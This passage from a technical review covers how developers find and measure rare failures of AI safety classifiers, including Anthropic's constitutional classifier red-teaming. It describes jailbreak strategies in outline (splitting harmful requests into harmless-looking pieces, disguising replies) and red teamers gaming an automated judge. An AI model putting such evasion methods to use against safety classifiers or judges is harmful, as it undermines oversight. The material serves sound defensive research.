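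An earlier project at Facebook found that such training can make ordinary performance worse. In each of three rounds, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had crowdworkers write 1,000 offensive messages that the current classifier labeled safe, then retrained the classifier. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, but the classifier's F1 score on its original test data also fell, from 83.3 to 78.0. The team also trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. It scored 41.8 on the adversarial messages, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on such messages, so the gain didn't come just from having more examples.

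### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Language models can now write the failures themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained the predecessor of the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*:

1. The team writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry.
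2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Software creates variations by translating or paraphrasing the text and by applying known styles of jailbreak.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, a process called automated red teaming.
5. The team trains the classifiers on all of this, along with a large collection of ordinary harmless text.

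The allowed list supplies harmless examples close to the boundary. School chemistry shares much of its vocabulary with chemical weapons, so a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry and unrelated small talk might flag school chemistry too. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, and expanding them was one of several changes they made to reduce false alarms.

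Lin and colleagues had tried a stricter version of this idea, paying workers $0.10 to turn a positive example into a negative one with as few changes as possible. This was never the best use of the budget, partly because the high price meant a smaller training set. A language model can write such examples far more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues list synthetic data aimed at the intended decision boundary as future work.

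Anthropic then had people attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

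But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of attacks in styles it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, human red teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how well the later version would resist determined human attackers.

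Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack systems with low refusal rates. The red teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others disguised the reply. The final version reads the request and reply together. A small probe first checks the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

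| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | Older design, retested for the 2026 paper | 2026 final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 4,720 hours | Automated tests only | 695,000 attempts | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | – | 4 | 0 |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without it | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% of the protected model's | Baseline for 2026 | 3.5% of the older design's |

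The 2026 paper reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But its own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall can't be due to the new design. The paper also reports that the new design uses 3.5% as much compute as the older one. If the older design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, the new one would add about 0.8%.

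Limited evidence suggests that the final version is harder to break. Red teamers found one serious weakness in it, meaning a method that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, compared with 13 in the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### What a find costs

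Red teaming is hard to compare with other approaches on cost per failure, because a "find" can be anything from a single sentence to a complete method of attack. The table gives the average cost in whatever unit is available.

| Method | What counts as a find | Average cost per find |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, p = 1/10,000 | A failure | 10,000 labels |
| Walter's exact walk, p = 1/10,000 | A failure | About 185 scored cases |
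| OpenAI's three pipelines | A threatening hate text | 149 labels |
| Random sample spread across scores | An error by a hate speech classifier | 11 labels |
| Game players | An error by the same classifier | 3.7 submissions |
| Facebook's crowdworkers, first round | An offensive message that passes | 1.3 messages |
| Facebook's crowdworkers, third round | An offensive message that passes | 5.5 messages |
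| Redwood's contractors with the tool | An injury that passes | 13 minutes, later 26 |
| Red teamers against Anthropic's older design | A serious weakness | About 53,000 attempts |
| Red teamers against Anthropic's final version | A serious weakness | 198,000 attempts (one find) |

The figure for game players leaves out the time they spent searching and the pages they chose not to submit after seeing the classifier's verdict. Redwood's figure includes search time but still compares well with random labelling. Redwood's random test found one miss per 50,000 passages, so a contractor labelling random passages would have to label 64 a second to match the rate of one miss every 13 minutes. This comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage, because the random test used thresholds of about 0.002, whereas the contractors' passages only had to score below 0.05 in the training rounds. Many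 more random passages would have passed at 0.05.

Failures become harder to find as a classifier improves, since retraining removes the weaknesses that are easiest to find. But a successful attack method can be much more useful than one labelled example, because software can apply it to hundreds of other requests, though the resulting examples will all share the same trick.

### When searchers keep returning to the same failures

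Walter's later walks tended to crowd into one region, and people also have favourite approaches. Against the later classifiers, Redwood's contractors mostly produced borderline injuries, but the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and got passages with direct injuries past the classifier. Search times may therefore have grown longer partly because the contractors had run out of ideas. Similarly, participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of its system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

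One remedy is to make searchers vary their approach. Lin and colleagues asked workers to rewrite sentences and banned any word that workers had already added more than 20 times. Dinan and colleagues gave workers a random topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, for half of their messages. Neither team reported how much difference this made.

Retraining between rounds also encourages red teamers to vary their attacks, because tricks that used to work start to fail. In the Facebook project, the share of successful messages containing profanity fell from 2.6% in the first round to 1.2% in the third, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Redwood's team switched to a retrained classifier partway through the manual round to encourage the same variety.

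The best evidence that variety helps comes from Sharma and colleagues, who kept the training set at a quarter of its full size and increased the number of ways software varied the text. The classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. The 95% success rate against held-out styles also suggests that training on many kinds of disguise helps with unfamiliar ones.

These variations change how a harmful request looks, but the kinds of harm still come from the constitution. If its writers overlook a kind of harm, paraphrasing won't add it. More varied training data also wouldn't fix some weaknesses, such as the older design's failure to catch replies that look harmless without the request.

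Searchers may also exploit the judge instead of the classifier. In the 2025 programme, an automated judge compared each answer with a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. In many of the most successful reports, searchers had reworded the questions so that they became nearly innocent, or had drawn out very long answers that matched more items on the list. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. A developer who added them to the training set as failures would train the classifier on the judge's mistakes.

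### Red-team finds and ordinary use

Red teaming doesn't sample from the deployment distribution, the mix of requests that a model receives in use. In Redwood's test set of tool-assisted passages, 84% were injurious, compared with 2.4% of random passages. The number of failures found per hour depends on the searchers' skill as well as the system's weaknesses, so it can't be converted into a failure probability. Importance sampling can't correct for the difference in distribution either, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to write a particular sentence.

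*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes the same problem in ordinary labelling projects. In its simulations, text searches helped a classifier get started when positives were rare, but the samples they found gave biased estimates of the classifier's performance. Attenberg and Provost noticed that filters, such as lists of suspicious phrases, also bias the test data. A classifier can then appear to work well because the test contains only the kinds of failure that the filter can find.

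A sample of past traffic is a limited guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt. A red team that responds to the classifier represents them better, even if paid volunteers working on a fixed set of questions are not typical attackers. False alarms, however, mostly affect ordinary users, so Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic for both generations of its classifier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to that traffic could improve the next classifier.

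## The case for random and spread-out samples

Boundary sampling, uncertainty sampling and red teaming all pick cases deliberately, so the labelled set doesn't resemble what the model produces in ordinary use. Sceptics argue that this makes the classifier's probabilities misleading, produces data that suits only one model, and wastes labels on cases that no model can learn. They would rather label random outputs, or spread the labels across many types of request, even though most of those outputs will be safe.

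### A classifier trained on 40% failures

Suppose targeted labelling has produced a training set with 40% failures, about the share of unsafe ads in Google's curated sets, and the classifier trained on it catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. On test data with the same mix, its precision (the share of flagged outputs that really are failures) is 98.5%. In deployment, only 1 output in 10,000 is a failure. Out of a million outputs, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 failures along with 9,999 safe outputs, so its precision is just under 1%.

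*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses the general formula

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)},$$

where p is the failure probability, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same relation to tools that predict violent crime. If 1% of cases are positive, a tool must flag positives at least 99 times as often as negatives for half its flags to be correct. The classifier above just manages that. At 1 in 10,000 the required ratio is 9,999, so a classifier that catches 99% of failures could wrongly flag only about one safe output in 10,000.

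As with a balanced starting set, the classifier's scores are misleading too. If they are accurate for a training set in which a share t are failures, the odds in use are

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{t/(1-t)}.$$

With t = 40% and p = 1/10,000, this divides the odds by about 6,700. A score of 0.99 then means a 1.5% chance of failure, and a score of 0.999 means 13%. Each round of targeted labelling can change t, so the same score may mean a different chance of failure after retraining.

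The formula works only if the failures and safe texts in the training set are typical of failures and safe texts in general. Boundary sampling picks safe texts that look harmful, so correcting for the 40% isn't enough to restore accurate probabilities.

The flagging threshold is easier to fix, and when failures are rare, fixing it takes almost no labels. If 0.01% of ordinary traffic is harmful and a classifier flags 0.1% of it, at least nine in ten flags are false alarms. The share of traffic flagged is therefore a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is why Anthropic could set thresholds on a collection of ordinary conversations. But the share flagged doesn't measure how many failures the classifier misses.

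### Correcting the bias with weights

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct error estimates that come from deliberately chosen cases. As in importance sampling, a case that was r times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling gets a weight of roughly 1/r. Their full formula also allows for the pool shrinking as the developer removes cases from it. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases,

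$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{r} + \frac{M-m}{N-m}\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where r compares the case's chance of selection with that of a random draw from the cases still in the pool. If the selection is purely random, r is 1 and so is every weight.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it can still vary widely. Suppose a pool of a million outputs has 100 failures, and a filter marks 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 90 of the failures. The developer labels 1,000 outputs, half from the suspicious group and half from the rest. Each suspicious output gets a weight of 0.02, and each of the others gets a weight of 1.98. In about 199 of 200 surveys, the sample includes none of the ten failures that the filter missed, and the estimate averages 90 failures per million. When the sample includes one of them, it adds 1,980 per million to the estimate. Even so, this survey is more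 precise than labeling 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the whole pool, which would include no failures nine times out of ten.

Weights can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. Ordinary uncertainty sampling always takes the most uncertain cases, so the rest have no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a small share of cases at random, which gives every case some chance.

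The bias is a good reason to distrust a classifier's scores, but a weaker reason to avoid training on chosen data. Weighting improved a linear regression, but neural networks that classified images performed about the same or slightly worse with it. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a neural network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low. Active selection favours hard examples, which raises the training error, and the two biases partly cancel. The researchers recommend weights mainly for evaluation, where this cancellation doesn't arise.

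### Data chosen by one model and used by another

Labelled data often outlasts the model used to help choose it. Anthropic, for example, published a redesigned classifier the year after its first. A developer in that position would want to reuse the old labels.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether data selected by active learning with one model helps train a different model. On four text classification tasks, they selected training sets using a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network, then trained every model on every set. On film reviews, one of the networks reached 67.2% accuracy with random data and 65.1% with data selected using the support vector machine. Most differences were similarly small. Active learning did better at recognising names in text, where the selected data consistently helped even when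 it was used to train a different model.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with three pretrained language models from the BERT family. The table shows how often data chosen by active learning beat random data in text classification.

| Study | Same model chose the data | Different model chose the data |
|---|---|---|
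| Lowell and colleagues | 60.9% | 37.5% |
| Jelenić and colleagues, from the start | 69% | 56% |
| Jelenić and colleagues, after the first 500 labels | 92% | 78% |

The newer results are stronger than they look because Jelenić and colleagues counted a gain only if it was statistically significant. After the first 500 labels, transferred data was significantly worse than random data in only 5 of 72 comparisons.

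Jelenić and colleagues also found evidence for spreading labels out. Over the whole labelling process, data from plain uncertainty sampling was worse than random data in 11 of 24 transfers, compared with 2 of 24 for BADGE, which also seeks variety. They suggest that uncertainty sampling concentrates on small patches of the boundary, and that these patches differ between models more than the boundary as a whole does.

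In recent work on larger models, data chosen by one model also transfers only partly to another. In *BLADE* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.3 after training on random data, 37.2 on data chosen by a model with 1.1 billion, and 43.8 on data it had chosen itself. The smaller model's choices gave about 43% of the gain that the larger model's own choices did. Changing model family can remove the gain entirely. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), examples chosen with a Qwen model gave a Llama model no advantage over a baseline that spread its examples across categories. An advantage appeared once the researchers recalculated each example's value on Llama. *SPICE* (2026) also reports poor transfer from Llama to Qwen, although data chosen by small models worked well for models with around 70 billion parameters.

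*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that, on some tests, a smaller model selected better training data than the model that would be trained on it. These four studies concern general language ability, not safety classification, but they suggest that a developer can reuse old labels and should also use the new model to select some new examples to label.

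### Cases that no model can learn

Uncertainty sampling selects cases the model is uncertain about. These can include both cases where one more label would help and cases the model lacks the information or ability to get right.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, none of the methods reliably beat random selection. To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this confidence stayed low throughout training, and the active learning methods chose large numbers of these questions early on. Many of them required the model to read words in the picture or know facts that the picture didn't show.

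When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest half of the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing only the hardest quarter or tenth helped less. This identifies the cause but isn't a practical remedy, because finding the hardest questions required labels for the whole pool. *Smart Cuts* (2025), a study of models that detect security flaws in code, takes a more practical approach. It starts from 207 known hard examples and steers selection away from similar ones. This method generally beat both ordinary active learning and random selection.

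Safety developers have to be more careful about discarding hard cases. A classifier that reads only replies may remain uncertain about recipes phrased as riddles, no matter how many an expert labels, because the information needed to classify them is in the prompt. Removing the riddles would reduce the labeling work but also hide real failures.

### When random selection is hard to beat

Random selection has also done well in recent tests with language models. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) found that active learning beat random selection in only 7 of 54 comparisons with 100 training sentences. Models improved more when trained on sentences they already translated fairly well than on those they translated badly. Measures of uncertainty and variety together explained at most 15% of the differences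 between random training sets of that size.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to safety, training models with up to 7 billion parameters to prefer harmless or helpful replies. The training data were pairs of replies in which a judge had marked the better one. Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs and a safety-specific judge, it lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability tests, mostly because performance collapsed in some runs. With active selection, it lost almost nothing.

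This is only weak evidence against labelling near the boundary. The active method first picked prompts with uncertain replies, but then chose the pairs whose two replies the model rated most differently, which are clear preferences rather than borderline ones.

Active learning has had mixed results in text classification. *ALPET* (2025) found that it gave small and inconsistent gains in classifying which Wikipedia sentences need a citation. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a support vector machine needed 875 actively chosen labels to reach 90% accuracy on public comments, compared with 2,075 randomly chosen ones, but the practical benefit was smaller for transformer models.

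Most of these tests don't involve a rare class, which is what targeted labelling is meant to find. Translation has none, and in most of the classification tasks a few hundred random labels include plenty of examples of each class. When Mussmann and colleagues looked for extremely rare duplicate questions, random sampling found only one, and no advantage in transfer or learnability can make up for having a single positive example. The case for random sampling is stronger when the rare class makes up around 1% of examples. At that rate, Silcock and Löwe found that random labelling produced a better hate speech classifier than uncertainty sampling.

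### Measuring what the classifier misses

To measure the miss rate, developers need failures that represent those in ordinary use, no matter how they choose the training data. A curated test set like Google's doesn't provide such failures.

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a classifier misses no more than 5% of failures. This takes at least 59 randomly drawn failures if the classifier catches them all, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, and more if it misses any. At a failure rate of p = 1/10,000, finding 59 failures takes an average of 590,000 random labels. Lowering the limit on missed failures to 1% raises the requirement to at least 299 failures and about 3 million labels.

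An automated judge could label that many outputs, but if it wrongly called one safe output in 1,000 harmful, it would report about 590 false failures alongside the 59 real ones. Most of these false failures would look like classifier misses, because the classifier would have passed those outputs.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels by dividing the pool into groups, or strata, usually by the classifier's score. The developer labels a random sample from each stratum and weights the results by the size of the stratum:

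$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

Stratum $h$ has a share $W_h$ of the pool, a failure rate $p_h$ and $n_h$ labels. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate by making $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

In a much larger pool with the same proportions as before, the filter marks 1% of outputs as suspicious, and these contain 90% of the failures. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 167,000 labels with the best split between suspicious and passed outputs, compared with a million random ones. About 77% of the labels go to the outputs that the filter passed, because the few failures there cause most of the uncertainty. If the suspicious group contained 99% of the failures, about 39,000 labels would be enough.

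In practice, nobody knows the failure rate of each stratum in advance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates the best split of labels without training an extra model, and comes close to the ideal on several benchmarks. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide labels among strata according to size and then favour likely errors within each. With 100 labels on handwritten digits, where the error rate was 1%, their method was nine times as efficient as random sampling. On breast cancer data, it was 1.65 times as efficient, while favouring likely errors without strata did slightly worse than random sampling.

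Active testing uses a second model to find likely errors. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced the method, and Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made it cheap enough for large models:

1. Give the second model a few labelled examples in its prompt.
2. Ask it to predict the label of every case in the pool.
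3. Draw cases for labelling at random, favouring those where its predictions disagree most with the tested model's.
4. Average the tested model's errors, using the weights from Farquhar and colleagues.

Berrada and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters could choose test cases for one with 70 billion. Across four datasets, including one in which 11% of sentences were hate speech, the typical squared error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random testing. Random testing could match this with about 50% more labels. The saving is useful but small for a developer who would otherwise need 590,000 labels, because the same reduction would still leave about 400,000 to collect.

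Active testing also magnifies labelling mistakes, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a large error. It failed in one test on film reviews, where 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss had incorrect labels. If the second model misses the same failures as the classifier, it will rarely select them, and the few it does select will have large weights, as in the survey above.

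### How much of the budget should be random

Developers already label a mix of random and targeted samples, so the useful question is what share should be random. OpenAI drew part of its moderation training data at random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that uses weighted sampling and language-model labels to make daily estimates of how common violations are.

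For evaluation, the random share limits how unstable the estimate can be. If a developer draws a share ε of the labels uniformly from the whole pool of N cases, every case has at least an ε/N chance of being selected, so no weight can exceed about 1/ε. That limit is 100 for a random share of 1%, 10 for 10%, and 2 for 50%.

For training, the value of random labels depends on how common failures are. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are random, the random ones will include about ten failures at a failure rate of 1%, possibly including some of a kind that nobody thought to look for. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is only a 10% chance that they include any failures. A developer facing failures that rare can keep the random share of the training set small and set thresholds on unlabelled traffic. The labels saved are more useful in a separate, weighted test sample, drawn mostly from outputs that the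 classifier passes.

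## When the score moves in steps or is only pass or fail

Random labelling works with any judge, even one that returns only pass or fail. Splitting relies on two assumptions about the score that language-model judges can violate. Its average of log(1/p) moves assumes that scores have a continuous distribution, so that no two cases tie. Its Markov chains assume that a small change to a case usually changes the score only a little.

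The two problems can occur separately. Suppose every input's score were an unrelated random number. No two inputs would tie, so a walk would still reach the top 1 in 10,000 in about nine moves. But the neighbours of a high-scoring case would score no better than any other cases, so each late move would take thousands of attempts, and the total would be back at about 10,000 evaluations. Suppose instead that the score is the number of rules, out of ten, that a text breaks. Deleting one word rarely changes that number by much, but a huge number of texts tie on zero.

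### What a tie costs

A score value on which many cases tie is called an atom. In a paper on discontinuous scores, Walter lets the walk draw its next case from all those that score at least as high as the current one, so that ties are allowed. For an atom at score d, he defines

$$\Delta = \frac{P(\text{score} > d)}{P(\text{score} \ge d)},$$

which is the share of cases at d or above that are strictly above it. The first draw to reach d or higher gets past the atom with probability Δ and otherwise lands on it. Each further draw from there has the same chance of escaping. The number of draws that land on the atom therefore has a geometric distribution with mean 1/Δ − 1. Adding up all the atoms below the failure threshold gives the average number of moves:

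$$E[M] = \log\frac{1}{p} + \sum_{d}\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_d} - 1 - \log\frac{1}{\Delta_d}\right).$$

The sum is the number of extra moves caused by the ties. An atom that holds 50% of the remaining cases adds 0.3 moves, one that holds 90% adds 6.7, and one that holds 99% adds 94.

The table applies this to the running example, where p = 1/10,000 and only the top grade counts as failure. "Evenly spread" means the same share of cases gets past each step. The last column assumes 20 attempts per conditional draw, as in Walter's earlier examples. Draws from the lowest grade are an exception because every case qualifies, so an ordinary random draw is enough.

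| Judge's scores | Moves, ties allowed | Moves, ties excluded | Evaluations per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 9.2 | 9.2 | 185 |
| 20 grades, evenly spread | 12 | 7.3 | 230 |
| 10 grades, evenly spread | 16 | 5.8 | 290 |
| 5 grades, one case in 10 passes each step | 36 | 3.6 | 550 |
| 3 grades, one case in 100 passes each step | 198 | 2.0 | 2,080 |
| Lowest grade for 999 cases in 1,000, continuous above it | 1,001 | 3.3 | 1,050 |
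| Pass or fail | 9,999 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

With a pass-or-fail judge, the walk is equivalent to random drawing. A handful of grades restores most of the saving if the steps between them are similar in size. Even spacing is best for any given number of grades, and one large step can take more moves than all the others combined. A step that only one case in a thousand gets past takes 999 moves by itself.

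The judge that Angell and colleagues used had five grades and counted the top two as harmful, which leaves three atoms below the threshold. At p = 1/10,000, a walk with that judge would take at least 62 moves. It would probably take many more, because most outputs are plainly harmless and would get the lowest grade.

A developer can easily check for this before starting a walk. If 1,000 random outputs all get the lowest grade, probably fewer than one in 300 outputs get past the first step, and the walk will need at least several hundred draws for that step.

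### Excluding ties only moves the cost

The third column of the table seems to solve this problem. If each draw must score strictly higher than the last, the walk visits each atom at most once, and the average number of visits falls from 1/Δ − 1 to 1 − Δ. With a pass-or-fail judge, the walk then takes about one move.

But that one move is a random draw from the failures, which is what the developer was looking for. Finding one by random drawing would still take 10,000 evaluations on average, and a Markov chain would need another failure to start from. If 1,000 walks run together, there is a 90% chance that none of their first draws is a failure.

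Even with a milder step, Δ = 0.01, only about ten of 1,000 cases lie above the atom, and all later cases descend from those ten. Walter warns that the population can then lose variety from one level to the next, and that the estimate of p can be zero.

### Walter's tests

Walter's first test follows a particle that drifts at random and scores how far it gets before falling back. About 60% of the runs fell straight back and tied on their starting score, so Δ was 0.396. The true p was 0.068, and Walter's corrected estimators all gave that value. By his formulas, treating the score as continuous would have given about 0.037 with ties allowed and 0.094 without.

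The second test is a satisfiability problem, in which 75 true-or-false variables must meet 325 conditions at once. The score is the number of conditions met, so it is a whole number. A random assignment meets all of them with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. With a continuous score and the same probability, a walk would take 44 moves, while Walter's walks took about 170 draws each. Random drawing would have taken about 10¹⁹ draws.

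Ties therefore made the walk about four times as long, but this increase is small compared with the number of draws the walk avoids relative to random drawing. The walks met about 66 different atoms. If these had been evenly spread, they would have required only 63 draws, so most of the extra draws came from a few large steps. Some of these steps had a Δ of around 0.01, and a single step of exactly that size would account for 99 draws.

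Walter kept every tied case as a possible starting point for later chains, so the extra draws weren't entirely wasted. He also compared his method with an earlier one that replaces the whole-number score with a continuous score designed for this problem. With about the same number of samples, the earlier method had a relative error of 33%, compared with 18% for his walk with ties allowed. He suggests that smoothing the score can make the conditional draws harder to approximate.

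### Random tie-breaking

Walter also recovers the log(1/p) law with a simple method: each case gets a random number between 0 and 1 as a tie-breaker, and a tied draw counts as a move only if its tie-breaker is the highest so far at that score. The tie-breakers make the stepped score continuous, so the number of counted moves again has a Poisson distribution with mean log(1/p). The usual formula then gives an unbiased estimate of p, and the engineer doesn't have to know in advance whether the score has atoms.

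The tie-breaker saves no evaluations, because the developer has to score a case to find out whether it ties. With a pass-or-fail judge, the developer still labels about 10,000 outputs per failure, and only around nine of them count as moves. The tie-breaker also makes the estimate less precise. For a single atom, the squared relative error is about log(1/Δ)/N with tie-breaking and (1 − Δ)/N with Walter's best estimator, a ninefold difference for the pass-or-fail judge.

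To shorten the search, a tie-breaker would have to carry information about which of two tied cases is closer to failure.

### Simulations that return only a class

Engineers have to deal with pass-or-fail results too. Some simulations report only whether the structure survived, and some return nothing at all for certain inputs because the calculation doesn't converge. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, reports that subset simulation and several other standard methods "break down completely" when they receive only pass or fail. His alternative uses the position of each tested case instead of its score:

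1. Convert the inputs to independent standard normal variables, so that rare cases lie far from the centre.
2. Place points on nested spheres that enclose 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on of all cases, and test them until one fails.
3. Scatter candidates around each known failure, and keep those whose two nearest tested points had opposite results.
4. From these candidates and the untested points on the spheres, test the one with the highest value of $\psi = \sqrt{f_c f_s}\;\ell^{\,n}$. Here n is the number of inputs, ℓ is the distance from the candidate to the nearest tested point, and $f_c$ and $f_s$ are the probability densities at those two places.
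5. To estimate p, assume that every untested case has the same result as the nearest tested one.

The quantity ψ roughly measures how much probability a test would settle. It is large for likely cases and for cases far from anything already tested, so the method refines the known boundary and explores new regions without a separate rule for each.

*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) replaces the nearest-neighbour rule with a mesh that joins the tested points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. The method treats a triangle's interior as safe if all its corners are safe, and triangles with both safe and failing corners contain the boundary. The table shows how both methods performed using only pass-or-fail results.

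| Test | Method | Inputs | p | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy circle, seven failure regions | Nearest neighbour | 2 | 0.0026 | About 70 for an accurate estimate |
| Four-branch function | Nearest neighbour | 2 | 0.0022 | About 80 for an accurate estimate |
| Product function, four failure regions | Mesh | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | About 100 for an accurate estimate |
| Flat boundary | Nearest neighbour | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | About 500 to reach the first failure |
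| Scattered islands of failure | Mesh | 2 | 0.073 | About 2,500 to find the 16 most central islands |

With two inputs, losing the numerical score adds surprisingly few evaluations. AK-MCS, which uses the score, took 96 evaluations on the four-branch function, although the best recent methods that use it took between 24 and 45.

Discarding the numeric scores can even help when they are misleading. Gerasimov and Vořechovský discuss an example by Breitung in which a system fails if one input exceeds 4 or another exceeds 5. The second kind accounts for only about 1% of failures, but the score rises much faster at first in that direction. Subset simulation follows the score, so it can end up finding only the rarer kind. A method that uses only pass or fail results can't be misled by the score in this way.

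*Adaptive Sequential Sampling for Reliability Estimation of Binary Functions* (Vořechovský, 2022) reports a flat-boundary test in which the method finds a one-in-a-million failure in 500 evaluations. Random drawing would need about 2,000 times as many on average. The method works because a boundary that ordinary cases almost never cross still cuts off a sizeable part of a large enough sphere. Its main limit is the number of inputs, n. The search for the first failure gets longer as n grows, because the engineer doesn't know which direction to try. After that, about one test in n fails, which is half of the tests with two inputs but only a tenth with ten. Vořechovský writes that problems with tens to hundreds of inputs "remain a challenge", and the mesh method is meant for no more than eight.

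The mesh method can also miss isolated failures, because it can surround a small island of failure with safe points and then treat the whole area as safe. In the scattered-islands test, Gerasimov and Vořechovský set aside every tenth evaluation to look for islands, and the search still took about 2,500 evaluations. The same number of random draws would have produced about 180 failures.

In a 2025 paper, Vořechovský went back to numerical scores and a Gaussian process, because the number of exploratory points that the class-only method needs grows dramatically with the number of input variables. A developer with a pass-or-fail judge would face the same problem. More fundamentally, the geometric methods need a first failure, a distance between inputs and a known centre to search outwards from, and text doesn't come with any of these.

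### How fine are language-model scores?

Most judges can give more than a pass or fail, but they use fewer distinct scores than their scales allow. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade replies to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. About 67% of pairs of replies to the same prompt tied, and 99% of the time the best of four replies had the same grade as at least one other.

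*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found similar ties on shorter scales. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both replies the same grade in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale, so a longer scale helps somewhat. But both studies graded general quality. On a scale of harm, a much larger share of outputs is likely to tie at the lowest score.

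In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two replies directly instead of grading them separately cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the separate grades had tied but the reference labels favoured one reply, the judge nearly always chose one when asked to compare, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Splitting needs an informative tie-breaker like this, because each step of the walk depends only on whether a new case ranks above the current one. Landesberg did not test the method on harm or in a walk. Comparisons can also be inconsistent, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, so a walk could return to the same case even though every step ranked above the last.

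A developer can also get a finer score from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible answers. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of grade 4 and a 40% chance of grade 5, and another reply a 60% chance of grade 4 and a 40% chance of grade 3. Both get a 4 if the judge reports only the likeliest grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the average instead,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n} n\,P(\text{grade} = n),$$

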